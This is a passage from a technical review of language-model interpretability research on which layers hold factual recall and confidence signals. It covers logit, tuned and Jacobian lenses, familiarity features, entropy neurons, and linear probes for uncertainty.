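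In a variant of the experiment that is more relevant to factual recall, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only at positions up to a chosen token and measured the effect at later positions. Skipping a layer in the second half of the stack had almost no effect on those later positions, except for a few layers at the very top. If this also holds for factual prompts, anything the model retrieves at "Needle" for use at the end of the prompt must be in place by about the middle layers, as the tracing results suggest.

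These results are closer to those of Lad and colleagues than they look. Csordás and colleagues recorded the largest change over all tokens and prompts, to catch dependencies that matter only occasionally, while Lad and colleagues averaged.

Csordás and colleagues go further, arguing that deep models waste much of their depth. Harder maths problems and questions with more steps did not shift the computation to later layers, although they tested only 20 examples per level. They also trained linear maps to predict the hidden states of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if the larger model had spread the same computation over more layers. This is weaker evidence than the skipping experiments, because a linear map can capture most of a hidden state and still miss a small feature that only the larger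 model has. The result still supports comparing models by relative depth, at least within a family. Refining a probability distribution is also useful for reading the model's confidence from it, so layers that do this are not wasted for that purpose.

### Why middle layers often give the best representations

If the second half concentrates on the next token, the middle layers should better capture what a text is about. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, tested this by using each layer's hidden states as summaries of a text. They ran 32 classification, clustering and ranking tasks on models including Pythia, Llama 3, BERT and Mamba. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one, by an average of 2 to 16 percentage points depending on the model. The best layer was often near the middle.

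Their explanation is that the middle layers discard noise. To measure this, they put a prompt's hidden states in the rows of a matrix $Z$ and take the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $ZZ^\top$. The entropy of the representation is then

$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}.$$

Four tokens have an entropy of 0 if their hidden states are identical, and $\log 4$, or about 1.39, if the states are perpendicular and of equal length. In Pythia, the entropy dips in the middle layers, and more deeply in larger models.

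Compression can't be the whole explanation, because BERT shows little of it and its intermediate layers still perform better than its last layer. A simpler explanation is that the last layer is too specialised for the training task. Results from image models fit this explanation better. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers of a model trained to predict the next patch of an image, but rose through to the last layer in four models trained in other ways.

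None of the 32 tasks tested whether the model knew an answer. The study gives a reason to try the middle layers, but no evidence that confidence is easiest to read there.

### Three different questions about depth

The case for the upper layers comes largely from Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, a method that chooses each token by comparing two layers. It applies the output matrix to the last layer $N$ and to an earlier layer $M$, the candidate whose distribution differs most from the final one, and scores each token $w$ by

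$$\log\frac{q_N(w)}{q_M(w)},$$

where $q$ is the probability at that layer. Suppose the question is the capital of Washington state. The final layer gives "Seattle" 0.5 and "Olympia" 0.4, and the earlier layer gives them 0.5 and 0.1. The ratios are 1 and 4, so after rescaling "Olympia" wins with 0.8. Only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's final probability can compete, since otherwise a tiny but growing probability could win.

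Chuang and colleagues assume that higher layers contribute more factual knowledge. When LLaMA-7B answered a question about the first Nigerian Nobel laureate, its next-word predictions kept changing until the last few layers for "Wole Soyinka" and "1986", but settled in the middle layers for words like "was" and words copied from the question. Their method raised LLaMA-7B's score from 25.6% to 32.2% on one multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, but lowered the 33-billion-parameter model's score from 31.7% to 30.5%.

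DoLa shows when the answer gains probability at the position where the model produces it, but not when the model retrieved it. Chuang and colleagues also cite the editing work of Meng and colleagues, but those edits worked best at the subject's last token and in the middle layers.

Three questions about depth are easy to confuse, but they can have different answers for the same prompt. One example is "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" in Pythia 2.8B, whose layers are numbered 0 to 31.

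| Question | Token position | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the model enrich the subject? | "Jordan" | 2 to 6 |
| Where does the answer reach the last position? | "of" | mainly 16 |
| Where does the output matrix rank the answer first? | "of" | probably in the 20s |

The depths for enrichment and arrival come from the athlete circuit of Nanda and colleagues. The depth in the bottom row is an estimate based on averages from Lad and colleagues. They found that Pythia's predictions approach their final form only after the midpoint and that prediction neurons are densest at about 85% of the depth, or around layer 27.

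The answer can arrive before it ranks first because another token may still have a higher score. Suppose that before layer 16 the hidden state at "of" gives "the" a score of 9 and "basketball" a score of 3. If an attention head then adds 4 to "basketball", its score rises to 7, which is still below the 9 for "the". The logit lens would show "basketball" on top only after later layers raised its score further or lowered the score of "the".

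For this fact, then, there is no contradiction between tracing at the subject, which points to early and middle layers, and DoLa's readings at the last position, which point to late ones. Some facts may still be retrieved late, because attention heads in upper layers can turn a subject directly into an answer. DoLa's curves don't show whether an answer was retrieved late or arrived earlier and was then promoted.

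### What the lenses can and cannot show

These comparisons also depend on the lens. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out that the logit lens treats the later layers as adding nothing to the hidden state. This is a poor approximation if those layers add roughly the same nonzero vector to every text. For example, if the output matrix has the row $(1,0)$ for "basketball" and $(0,1)$ for "the", and the hidden state is $(2,3)$, the logit lens favours "the" by 3 to 2. But if the later layers add $(0,-2)$ on average, the better estimate of the final hidden state is $(2,1)$, which favours "basketball".

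The coordinates also drift from layer to layer, so the same direction can represent different things at different depths. In BLOOM and a small OPT model, the logit lens's top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the average distribution from the lens differed from the final one by 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, the average predictions of the smallest and largest Pythia models that Belrose and colleagues compared differ by 0.0068 bits. High entropy from the lens in an early layer may therefore come from a poor fit between the lens and that layer rather than from uncertainty in the model.

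Liang and colleagues give a formula that covers the newer lenses too:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(\rho\,h^{(\ell)})\big),$$

where norm is the model's final rescaling step and $\rho$ is a fixed map. The logit lens leaves the hidden state unchanged. The tuned lens replaces it with $A_\ell h^{(\ell)} + b_\ell$, where the constant $b_\ell$ stands in for the average missing additions and the matrix $A_\ell$ corrects the drift. Belrose and colleagues train both to reproduce the final layer's distribution. They don't train on the true next word, which might teach the lens things the model doesn't know.

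In GPT-2 Small, Balogh found that after layer 4 the tuned lens ranked the true next token first for 12.6% of tokens, compared with 5.9% for the logit lens. With the tuned lens, accuracy still rose more slowly in the early layers, by about 1.5 percentage points per layer, compared with 5.3 in layers 7 to 9. The logit lens's inaccuracy therefore explains only part of the slow start that Lad and colleagues saw.

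The tuned lens has a drawback of its own. Because it learns to forecast the output, it can skip intermediate results. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, proposed the Jacobian lens, the J-lens mentioned earlier. Its matrix is

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h^{(L)}_{t'}}{\partial h^{(\ell)}_{t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

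Here $h^{(L)}_{t'}$ is the final hidden state at position $t'$, and the average runs over positions and a thousand prompts. The lens therefore shows words that the model is disposed to write now or later. In one test, the researchers told Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out $3^2-2$ while copying an unrelated sentence. In the middle of a copied word, the J-lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven" in successive layers, and it showed the next piece of the word only in the last layers.

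The J-lens gave meaningful readings from about 38% to 92% of the depth. Nearer the output it mostly showed the next token, and in the first third it returned noise. That noise could mean the early layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or that the lens fails there. Gurnee and colleagues have one piece of evidence, obtained without the lens, that the boundary is real. When they blended the input vectors of two country names, the hidden state followed the mixture smoothly in early layers and switched sharply to one country from about the depth where the lens readings became meaningful.

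However, the token directions that the J-lens picks out explain at most a tenth of the variation in the hidden states beyond what random directions would explain. A confidence signal could easily lie in the rest, where any lens that reads single tokens would miss it.

### How the last layers change a prediction

The top prediction in the middle layers can still change near the output. Lad and colleagues found that in some Pythia models the entropy of the logit lens predictions rises again in the last layers, which suggests that those layers reduce overconfidence in the prediction.

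Balogh's 2026 study examines the final feed-forward layer in more detail, but only in GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model with 124 million parameters. It compares the probability of the true next token with and without that layer on 204,800 tokens, and groups the tokens by how many of seven neurons are active. These neurons respond to most ordinary text, so a high count indicates a routine context.

| Active neurons (of 7) | Tokens | Change in the true token's probability, in percentage points |
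|---|---|---|
| 0 | 206 | +18.7 |
| 2 | 3,051 | +4.5 |
| 4 | 12,617 | +1.4 |
| 5 | 34,155 | −0.4 |
| 7 | 77,950 | −2.0 |

The layer helps in unusual contexts and lowers the correct token's probability in routine ones. At least five of the seven neurons were active for 89% of the tokens, and over the whole sample the correct token's probability fell by about one percentage point. When all seven were active, the layer lowered that probability overall, but it moved the correct token into first place 7,674 times and out of it only 3,530 times. An output probability and a reading taken just before this layer can therefore differ in both ranking and calibration. The comparison is imperfect because removing the layer gives the output matrix a kind of state it was not trained on.

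Balogh traced the prediction for "In 1969, astronauts landed on the" through the final feed-forward layer. The residual stream already favoured "moon" before this layer. Adding the contribution of five neurons that promote common words moved "the" to the top, and adding the remaining neurons moved "moon" back. The model adds all these contributions at once, so "the" never ranks first in an actual forward pass, but the example shows how strongly they oppose one another.

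The same layer seems to retrieve few facts by itself. Balogh added up the contributions of its roughly 3,040 less interpretable neurons on 160 factual prompts, and the right answer ranked in the top ten for only 18. "Second" ranked first after "300,000 km per", but "Paris" ranked 6,092nd for the prompt about France. This is evidence against the idea that facts enter at the very end, but other models may differ, and the test does not cover earlier feed-forward layers.

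### Depth and token position

The information available for reading uncertainty depends on the token position as well as the layer. In the basketball prompt, a classifier can usually read the sport at "Jordan" by layer 6. At "of", layer 6 is well before the layer where the main attention head brings in the sport. If information about the relation reaches "of" before information about the subject in Pythia, as it does in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the layer 6 hidden state there may show that the answer should be a sport but not whether the model has information about this athlete.

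At the last position, reading after layer 16 allows the answer to reach that position first, and reading before the final layers avoids some of the changes they make. At "Jordan", a reader can use a much earlier layer, but it can't take into account a question that comes after the name. Using the same reader in an 80-layer model would mean replacing layer 16 with the layer at the same relative depth, roughly layer 40, and checking again at each token position.

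## How success or failure of recall produces a confidence signal

A model's confidence could come from the same components that recall the answer. If the early layers add a lot of information at the last token of an athlete's name, that information could itself be the signal that the model knows him. Or separate components could estimate how likely the model is to know the answer without using the recalled fact, for example from how familiar the name is. The two mechanisms would give the same result on most questions, but a model with separate components could be confident about a fact it had failed to retrieve, or decline to answer when it had the fact.

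### Intervening on answers and confidence together

In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same interventions change both a model's answers and its confidence. They studied eight Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. For each question, they sampled 32 answers and recorded what share was correct. They then trained a logistic regression probe to predict that share from the last layer's hidden state at the last token of the question. The probe's output estimates P(IK). Unlike Kadavath and colleagues, they kept the model fixed, so the probe could only use information already in the hidden state.

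The questions came from five datasets. Two consist of open-ended questions (TriviaQA and WebQuestions) and two of multiple-choice questions (MMLU and ARC). The fifth, CounterFact, served only for causal tracing. Teplica and colleagues replaced the vectors of the subject's tokens with zeros and measured how much each restored state brought back of the right answer's probability $m$ and of the probe's output $p$. If both depend on the same components, each restoration should bring back the same fraction of both:

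$$\frac{\hat m - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{p - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

Suppose zeroing the subject lowers the probe's output from 0.8 to 0.2 and the right answer's probability from 0.7 to 0.1. If restoring one state raises the probe's output to 0.5, halfway back, the formula predicts that the answer's probability will also recover halfway, to 0.4.

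The formula has no adjustable parameters, yet in most cases it explained more than 60% of the variance in the answer's probability ($R^2 > 0.6$). Teplica and colleagues shuffled the locations at random to see how well the formula would fit by chance. It fitted the real data significantly better than the shuffled data, at the 5% level, for 403 of 414 combinations of model and question. The important states were where Meng and colleagues had found them, in earlier layers at the subject and in later layers at the last token.

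In a second experiment, they set the output of one attention or feed-forward layer to zero at a time. They predicted that accuracy would fall by the absolute change in the probe's output. This prediction was better than chance for 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset, counting two halves of ARC separately. The fit was looser than for tracing, with a reported median $R^2$ of 0.33. The 38 values in the paper's appendix have a higher median, about 0.5, but they range from −0.81 to 0.93. Six are negative, so in those cases always guessing the average accuracy would have been more accurate.

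Large models often tolerate the loss of a single layer, so a third experiment removed random sets of components, with each component having a 20% chance of removal. A regression then estimated how much each component contributed to accuracy and to the probe's output. The two sets of estimates were correlated more strongly than expected by chance in 31 of 32 cases, but they shared only 6% to 53% of their variance.

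### How much the overlap proves

Teplica and colleagues conclude that answers and uncertainty come largely from the same parts of the model. The statistical tests support only the weaker claim that the overlap is greater than chance.

General damage could also produce much of the overlap in the ablation experiments. Zeroing certain early or late layers leaves a model unable to write coherent text, which lowers its accuracy and disturbs any probe that reads its hidden states. This seems to be a serious problem, because a probe that measures confidence poorly can evidently pass the test. On one half of ARC, the probe for Llama 2 13B had a balanced accuracy of 50.1%, so its yes-or-no predictions of whether the model had answered correctly were no better than chance. Yet the ablation prediction for that combination had an $R^2$ of 0.84, the second highest of the 38. Single ablations also gave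 a better-than-chance fit in 11 of 12 cases on arithmetic problems, which don't require recalling facts about a subject, so the overlap isn't specific to factual recall.

Tracing is less exposed to this problem because it removes only the subject. Its main limitation here is that the probe reads the last layer, after everything that could affect either the answer or the confidence. Suppose, for example, that one head uses the hidden state at an athlete's name to estimate whether the model has stored facts about him, and another extracts his sport from the same state. Damaging the layers that add information about him to that state would harm both the confidence and the answer, even though they come from different heads. Teplica and colleagues found that the answer and the confidence often reached the last position through heads in different layers. They consider these differences small, but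 the pattern would also fit a shared lookup in the early layers followed by separate heads for the answer and the confidence.

The probe's confidence and the probability of the right answer differ more clearly on some individual questions. When the model was asked who owns Google Street View, restoring the vector of "Google" after zeroing the whole subject lowered the probability of the right answer, "Google", but raised the probe's confidence. Teplica and colleagues suggest that the model has a mechanism to avoid copying words from the question. They also think that when the probe is confident and the model is wrong, the probe may be tracking the computation that leads to the wrong answer.

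A stronger test is to change confidence directly and see what happens to the answer.

### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for a signal of familiarity at the last token of a name. They asked Gemma 2 2B and 9B for attributes of basketball players, films, cities and songs, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

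They then examined sparse autoencoder features at each layer. A feature's separation score is

$$s = f_{\text{known}} - f_{\text{unknown}},$$

where each $f$ is the share of names for which the feature is active. A feature that is active for 80% of known players and 10% of unknown ones scores 0.7. To avoid features that only detect, say, famous players, Ferrando and colleagues used each feature's lowest score across the four categories and chose the feature for which this was highest. Reversing the subtraction gave them the best feature for unknown names. In the smaller model, the known feature was active for "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the unknown feature for "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

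In the smaller model, which has 26 layers, the scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off. This is proportionally slightly deeper than the first six of 28 layers, where Yona and colleagues found most of their neurons for single entities. A model might identify a name first and detect shortly afterwards whether it has facts about it, but comparing two different models gives only weak evidence for that order.

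The features are not very reliable detectors. When the models were given the titles of 283 songs released after their training data ended, the "unknown" feature was active for 53% of titles in the smaller Gemma model, 55% in the larger one and 76% in Llama 3.1 8B. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that some titles may have appeared in the training data as ordinary phrases.

The features might also respond to how predictable a name's tokens are rather than to knowledge about the name. Ferrando and colleagues measured the correlation between the features' activity and token predictability on web text, found that it never exceeded 0.07, and called it negligible. That conclusion is premature for the known feature in the smaller model, which was active on only 0.6% of tokens. If we treat this feature as simply on or off, its measured correlation of 0.067 means that it is active on tokens whose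 predictability is, on average, almost a full standard deviation above the mean. The unknown feature in that model had a correlation of zero, so predictability is a less likely explanation for its activity.

### Steering refusals and recall

To test whether the features influence behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues gave the chat version of the smaller Gemma model questions about unfamiliar names. They added a feature's direction to the hidden state at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the question. Adding the unknown direction made the model refuse nearly every time, while adding the known direction reduced refusals slightly. For example, the model refused a question about a nonexistent player called Wilson Brown without steering, but gave a made-up answer when the known direction was added.

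These interventions were large, with an added vector about twice as long as the hidden state, and the results were sometimes erratic. When asked about a player called Leo Barnhorst, the model refused at moderate strengths but described him as a soccer player at a higher strength that was still within the range used for the main tests. A gentler experiment, in which the researchers changed the model's weights so that no component could write in the unknown direction, gives better evidence. Refusals fell sharply. Results in the larger models were weaker, and in Llama 3.1 8B the known direction did not reduce refusals at all.

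Ferrando and colleagues found the features with autoencoders trained on the base model, before it was trained as a chatbot. The features still affect the chatbot's refusals, which suggests that later training linked refusal to a familiarity signal the base model already had.

The signal also affects recall. Two attention heads in layers 18 and 20 of the smaller Gemma model extract an entity's attributes and pass them to the last position. These heads attended more to known names. Adding the unknown direction reduced their attention even to known names, and adding the known direction increased it. Each feature was tested against ten random features per model. The known feature raised attention significantly more than the random features in all ten tests for each Gemma model and in seven for Llama. The unknown feature lowered it significantly more in nine tests for the smaller Gemma, one for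 the larger and ten for Llama. In at least some models, then, a signal that a name is unfamiliar can help cause recall to fail, as well as predict the failure.

The features are separate from any particular fact, but they influence the attention heads that extract facts. Intervening on them would therefore affect both the answer and the confidence, as Teplica and colleagues observed. This makes it harder to tell whether confidence has its own mechanism.

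Ferrando and colleagues also looked for uncertainty about the question as a whole. In an older Gemma chat model with 2 billion parameters, they compared features just before the answer between questions the model answered correctly and questions it got wrong, excluding refusals. The best feature, in layer 13 of 18, separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.73. On ordinary text, it was active in sentences about undisclosed or unknown things, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. The model seems to use a general concept of the unknown when its answer is likely to be wrong.

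### Refusal as the default

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, March 2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers replaced the feed-forward layers with a more interpretable approximation and traced how its features influence each other and the output. In the circuit they found, refusal is the default because features that represent being unable to answer are active for questions in general. Features for known names or answers suppress them.

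When the model is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, familiarity with his name suppresses the refusal features, which are on by default, and other features supply "basketball". When it is asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name, the refusal features are not suppressed enough, and the model says it can't answer. Artificially activating the features for known answers made the model claim that Batkin plays chess.

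The circuit can misfire because it responds to how familiar a name is, not to whether the model has recalled the particular fact requested. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Anthropic's explanation is that his name was familiar enough to turn off the refusal features, although the model had not retrieved one of his papers. With refusal turned off, the model can give a plausible but wrong answer, possibly supplied by relation heads like those that Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda found in other models.

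This gives a specific reason to expect confident errors about well-known people. But the evidence comes from detailed traces of individual prompts through an approximation of one model, so it does not show how common these errors are, what share of false answers arises this way, or how often the model declines to answer a question about an obscure person even though it has the fact.

The circuit also makes refusals a poor substitute for a confidence score. Suppose the refusal features have a baseline activity of 5, and a familiar name lowers it by 6. The model would then attempt every question about that person, including questions it has no information on. A better control signal would depend on both the person and the relation being asked about.

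### Predicting how much a model knows about a subject

Familiarity with a name might show how many facts the model knows on average, though it can't show whether the model knows a particular fact. *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token* (Gottesman and Geva, 2024) introduces a probe for this, called KEEN. The model reads "This document describes" followed by a name, with no question, and KEEN uses the hidden states at the name's last token.

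KEEN takes these states from three neighbouring layers about three-quarters of the way up the stack. It rescales their entries to a common range, averages the three vectors into one vector $z$ and computes

$$\hat y = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta\cdot z}}.$$

Gottesman and Geva fitted the weights $\theta$ so that $\hat y$ matched the share of questions about the subject that the model answered correctly. They used 3,472 subjects, with an average of 5.3 questions each, and tested the probe on subjects outside its training data. The table gives the range of correlations with accuracy across six models from the GPT-2, Pythia, LLaMA2 and Vicuna families.

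| Predictor | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.25–0.32 |
| Output of the last feed-forward layer | 0.49–0.59 |
| Output of the last attention layer | 0.50–0.63 |
| KEEN | 0.58–0.68 |

A correlation of 0.58 to 0.68 means KEEN explains between a third and just under half of the variance in accuracy between subjects. It also works for longer text: when trained on short biographies written by the models, it predicted the share of correct claims with correlations of up to 0.77.

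These results fit the earlier finding that a subject's hidden state accumulates related attributes. A version of KEEN that uses scores for vocabulary tokens also supports this. Tokens that raised its prediction were often meaningful, such as "Senator", "Quantum" and "Movie", while tokens that lowered it were mostly fragments and abbreviations. One explanation is that the hidden state of a little-known subject contains few attributes, so its strongest tokens are close to noise. But "Senator" may raise the prediction only because the model does well on politicians in general. If so, KEEN is partly recognising topics.

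KEEN might also be measuring fame. The weak results for page views do not rule this out, because page views are extremely uneven and correlation measures only a straight-line relationship. When Gottesman and Geva put page views on a logarithmic scale with a cut-off, the page-view correlation for biographies by Vicuna 13B rose from 0.37 to 0.65, almost the same as KEEN's 0.66. KEEN still did better in every other comparison.

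Fine-tuning a model on a subject's Wikipedia article addresses this objection more directly, because it doesn't make the subject any more famous. Gottesman and Geva did this with LLaMA2 7B for 20 subjects, one at a time. On average, accuracy on the subject rose by 0.16 and the subject's KEEN score rose by 0.18, although the probe had not changed. At least some of what KEEN measures must therefore be knowledge in the weights or something that rises with it.

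The same training lowered the model's accuracy on other subjects while leaving their KEEN scores roughly constant. For one fine-tuned model, Gottesman and Geva selected 85 subjects on which average accuracy had dropped from 0.50 to 0.24. They copied the hidden states of the subject's tokens from an intermediate layer into a layer near the end, skipping most of the upper layers. Accuracy returned almost to its original level. The facts were apparently still in the subject's hidden state, but the upper layers no longer produced them. However, the test was lenient because it counted a question as correct if copying from any one of four layers gave the right answer.

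In those cases, the high scores at the subject accurately reflected the information in the hidden state but mispredicted the output. KEEN's scores are lower for subjects on which the model more often says it doesn't know, but a single score per subject can't show which questions the model will get wrong. Napoleon gets the same score whether the question is where he was born or which military academy he attended.

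### Neurons that adjust confidence at the output

The model computes familiarity features and the hidden states KEEN uses before it produces an answer. Some feed-forward neurons in the last layer also change the model's output confidence, without adding information about the subject. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how these "entropy neurons" work.

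They depend on a rescaling step that earlier sections mostly left out. Before the output matrix $W_U$ turns the final hidden state into scores, the model divides the state by a measure of its length. Suppose a neuron adds a vector of length $c$ in a direction that the output matrix almost ignores. If this direction is perpendicular to the hidden state $x$, the scores become approximately

$$\frac{W_U\,x}{\sqrt{\|x\|^2 + c^2}},$$

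up to a constant factor. The neuron has added almost nothing to any token's score directly, but it has made the state longer, so the division shrinks every score in the same proportion.

For example, let $\|x\| = 1$ and the scores be 4 for "Canberra", 2 for "Sydney" and 0 for "Melbourne". If these were the only tokens, their probabilities would be 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. A neuron that adds $c = \sqrt 3$ doubles the length, so the scores halve to 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. "Canberra" still comes first, but the entropy rises from 0.44 to 0.83.

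In GPT-2 Small, Stolfo and colleagues found that about a dozen of the 768 dimensions of the hidden state have almost no effect on the output scores. They chose six last-layer neurons that had unusually long value vectors but little direct effect on the choice between tokens. These neurons wrote almost entirely into those dimensions. Standard training penalises large weights, so neurons with such long value vectors probably serve some purpose.

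To test the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron's coefficient at its average, once letting the rescaling change in response and once holding it constant. Holding it constant made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for the entropy neurons it removed a substantial part of their effect on the model's loss, and in some cases most of it. They also found entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma and LLaMA2 models with up to 7 billion parameters.

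The neurons seem to help mainly by limiting the damage from confident errors. One of the strongest in GPT-2 Small slightly worsens predictions that are already correct, but prevents very large losses when the model strongly favours a wrong token. It responds particularly to repeated text. When Stolfo and colleagues gave the model 100 tokens followed by the same 100 tokens, the model's confidence rose sharply on the repeat. Holding the neuron at its earlier average then reduced the entropy by up to a further 70%, so the neuron had been limiting the model's confidence. Disabling the attention heads that detect repetition made the neuron less active.

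A second group, which Stolfo and colleagues call token frequency neurons, moves the output towards or away from the overall frequencies of words. These frequencies are a sensible fallback when the model has little other information. Surprisingly, one of these neurons in Pythia 410M lowers confidence by suppressing common words and promoting rare ones. The researchers attribute this to the model's tendency to predict common words more often than they occur.

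These neurons regulate confidence and don't store facts about a subject, so not every neuron in a feed-forward layer stores facts, even though these layers have a key-value form. They also differ from the neurons that other researchers have selected for activity that predicts false answers.

### Entropy neurons and remembered facts

Copying text from the context can compete with factual recall. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) gave models prompts such as "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is". A model can copy "Japanese" from the context or recall "English" from its weights. Holding 12 entropy neurons at their average values switched the answer of Microsoft's Phi-1.5 from "English" to "Japanese". Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying and play a significant role in whether a model relies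 on context or memory.

Holding entropy neurons at their averages had a small effect, though one distinguishable from chance. In Phi-1.5, it changed 0.4% of remembered answers to the copied one, compared with 0.2% for random neurons. Where the model had originally given neither answer, 2.5% of cases switched to copying, compared with 0.3% for random neurons. In Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B, entropy neurons also had a larger overall effect than most random sets, but the difference was less clear.

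It is also unclear whether these switches come from the mechanism Stolfo and colleagues described. The models always chose the most probable token, and shrinking all scores in proportion doesn't change which token that is. So the switches must come from the neurons' small direct effects on particular tokens, or from constant terms that some models add after the rescaling.

The rescaling matters more for reading uncertainty than these rare switches do. An output probability of 0.6 can mean that the model recalled little, or that it recalled the answer clearly and neurons in the last layer lowered its confidence. A probe attached before that layer misses the adjustment, even when it usefully corrects overconfidence.

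## How probes read uncertainty, and from which layer

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a small neural network to judge from a language model's hidden states whether a statement was true. Their method, SAPLMA, still serves as a baseline. Most later confidence probes keep its basic design, in which the language model stays fixed and a separate classifier reads the hidden state after one of the model's layers. Researchers disagree about which layer to read, even for the same model.

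### Training a probe

Training a probe for confidence in factual answers takes six steps:

1. Collect several thousand questions with known answers, and divide them into a training, a validation and a test set.
2. Let the model answer each question and grade the result. The label $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, or the share of correct answers if the model answers several times.
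3. Choose a token position, such as the last token of the question, and save the hidden state $h$ there after every layer.
4. For each layer, use the training set to fit a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ that turn $h$ into a probability $p$ close to $y$.
5. Compare the layers on the validation set and keep the best one.
6. Measure that probe's AUROC and calibration on the test set.

The formula in step 4 is

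$$p = \sigma(w\cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Fitting the probe means finding the $w$ and $b$ that minimise the average of $-y\log p-(1-y)\log(1-p)$, usually with a penalty on large weights. If $h=(2,\,0.5)$, $w=(1,-2)$ and $b=0.5$, the score before applying $\sigma$ is 1.5 and $p$ is 0.82. The loss is 0.20 if the answer was correct and 1.70 if it was wrong.

A linear probe can fit its training questions perfectly without learning anything that applies to new ones. Hidden states in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 entries, so a probe can almost always separate 4,096 training questions perfectly into two groups, even if the labels are random. The probe therefore has to be tested on questions it wasn't trained on.

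In *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025) trained logistic regression probes at every layer of nine models, using 16 datasets ranging from trivia to mathematics and programming. Their probes read the hidden state before the model begins its answer. In *KA2L*, Yin, Tang and colleagues (2026) also read the hidden state at the end of the question, but used a larger probe with four linear layers and a nonlinear function. They trained it to predict whether the model's sampled answers would have high semantic entropy, so nobody had to grade the answers.

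### Choosing the layer on the wrong data

Step 5 needs its own set of questions. On a test set with 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, the AUROC of a probe that detects nothing varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.04. If 32 such probes, one for each layer, have independent errors, the highest AUROC will be about 0.58 on average. A researcher who uses the test set both to pick the best layer and to report its score would therefore seem to have found a weak signal.

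Choosing the best layer on the test set also inflates the scores of useful probes. If all 32 layers had a true AUROC of 0.75 and independent errors, the best would score about 0.82 on this test set. Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so their errors are not fully independent. If the 32 layers behaved like five independent ones, the best score would be about 0.79. With 10,000 test questions instead of 200, the inflation would be at most 0.01. Choosing the layer on a validation set removes the inflation, because the test questions then play no part in the choice.

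Yin and colleagues set aside a validation set but chose each model's layer by its performance on the test set. Their probe beat a linear probe for semantic entropy by 0.02 to 0.07 in AUROC on TriviaQA, and some of that lead may come from this choice of layer.

Cohen and colleagues split each dataset into a training and a test part, and their main table gives only the best layer's accuracy. If they chose that layer on the test part, these figures are inflated too. But the table gives an accuracy of 0.444 for the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. Guessing would give 0.5, so this would be a strange result if they had picked the best of 16 layers on the same questions.

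### Confidence scores that need no labels

Some methods skip training and compute a score directly from the hidden states. Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, put the question in a prompt that asks the model whether it can answer accurately, yes or no. The model doesn't have to reply. Instead, they apply the output matrix to the hidden state at each token $n$ and layer $\ell$, and compare the scores of "Yes" and "No". If $e_{\text{Yes}}$ and $e_{\text{No}}$ are the two tokens' rows in the output matrix, the probability of "Yes" is

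$$P_n^{(\ell)} = \sigma\big((e_{\text{Yes}}-e_{\text{No}})\cdot h_n^{(\ell)}\big).$$

This is the probe formula with $b=0$. The output matrix supplies the weights that a probe would have to learn from graded answers.

Their score, Internal Confidence, is a weighted average of these probabilities:

$$IC=\sum_n\sum_\ell a_n\,b_\ell\,P_n^{(\ell)}, \qquad b_\ell=\frac{e^{-\alpha(L-\ell)^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\alpha(L-j)^2}}.$$

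$L$ is the last layer, and the token weights $a_n$ fall off in the same way from the last token. The researchers set $\alpha=1$ throughout, which gives the last layer 72% of the weight, the one before it 27%, and all the others together about 1%. Combined with the token weights, this puts about 97% of the total on the last two layers at the last two tokens, so Internal Confidence hardly uses the middle layers.

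Chen and colleagues made this choice to avoid needing graded answers, which they would have needed to find the best single layer and token position. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K validation questions, the best single reading came from layer 27, before the last token. They also tested a plain average over layers and tokens. The table shows AUROCs averaged over TriviaQA, GSM8K and a set of science questions.

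| Model | Last layer and token only | Plain average | Internal Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 0.598 | 0.574 | 0.598 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.555 | 0.617 | 0.642 |
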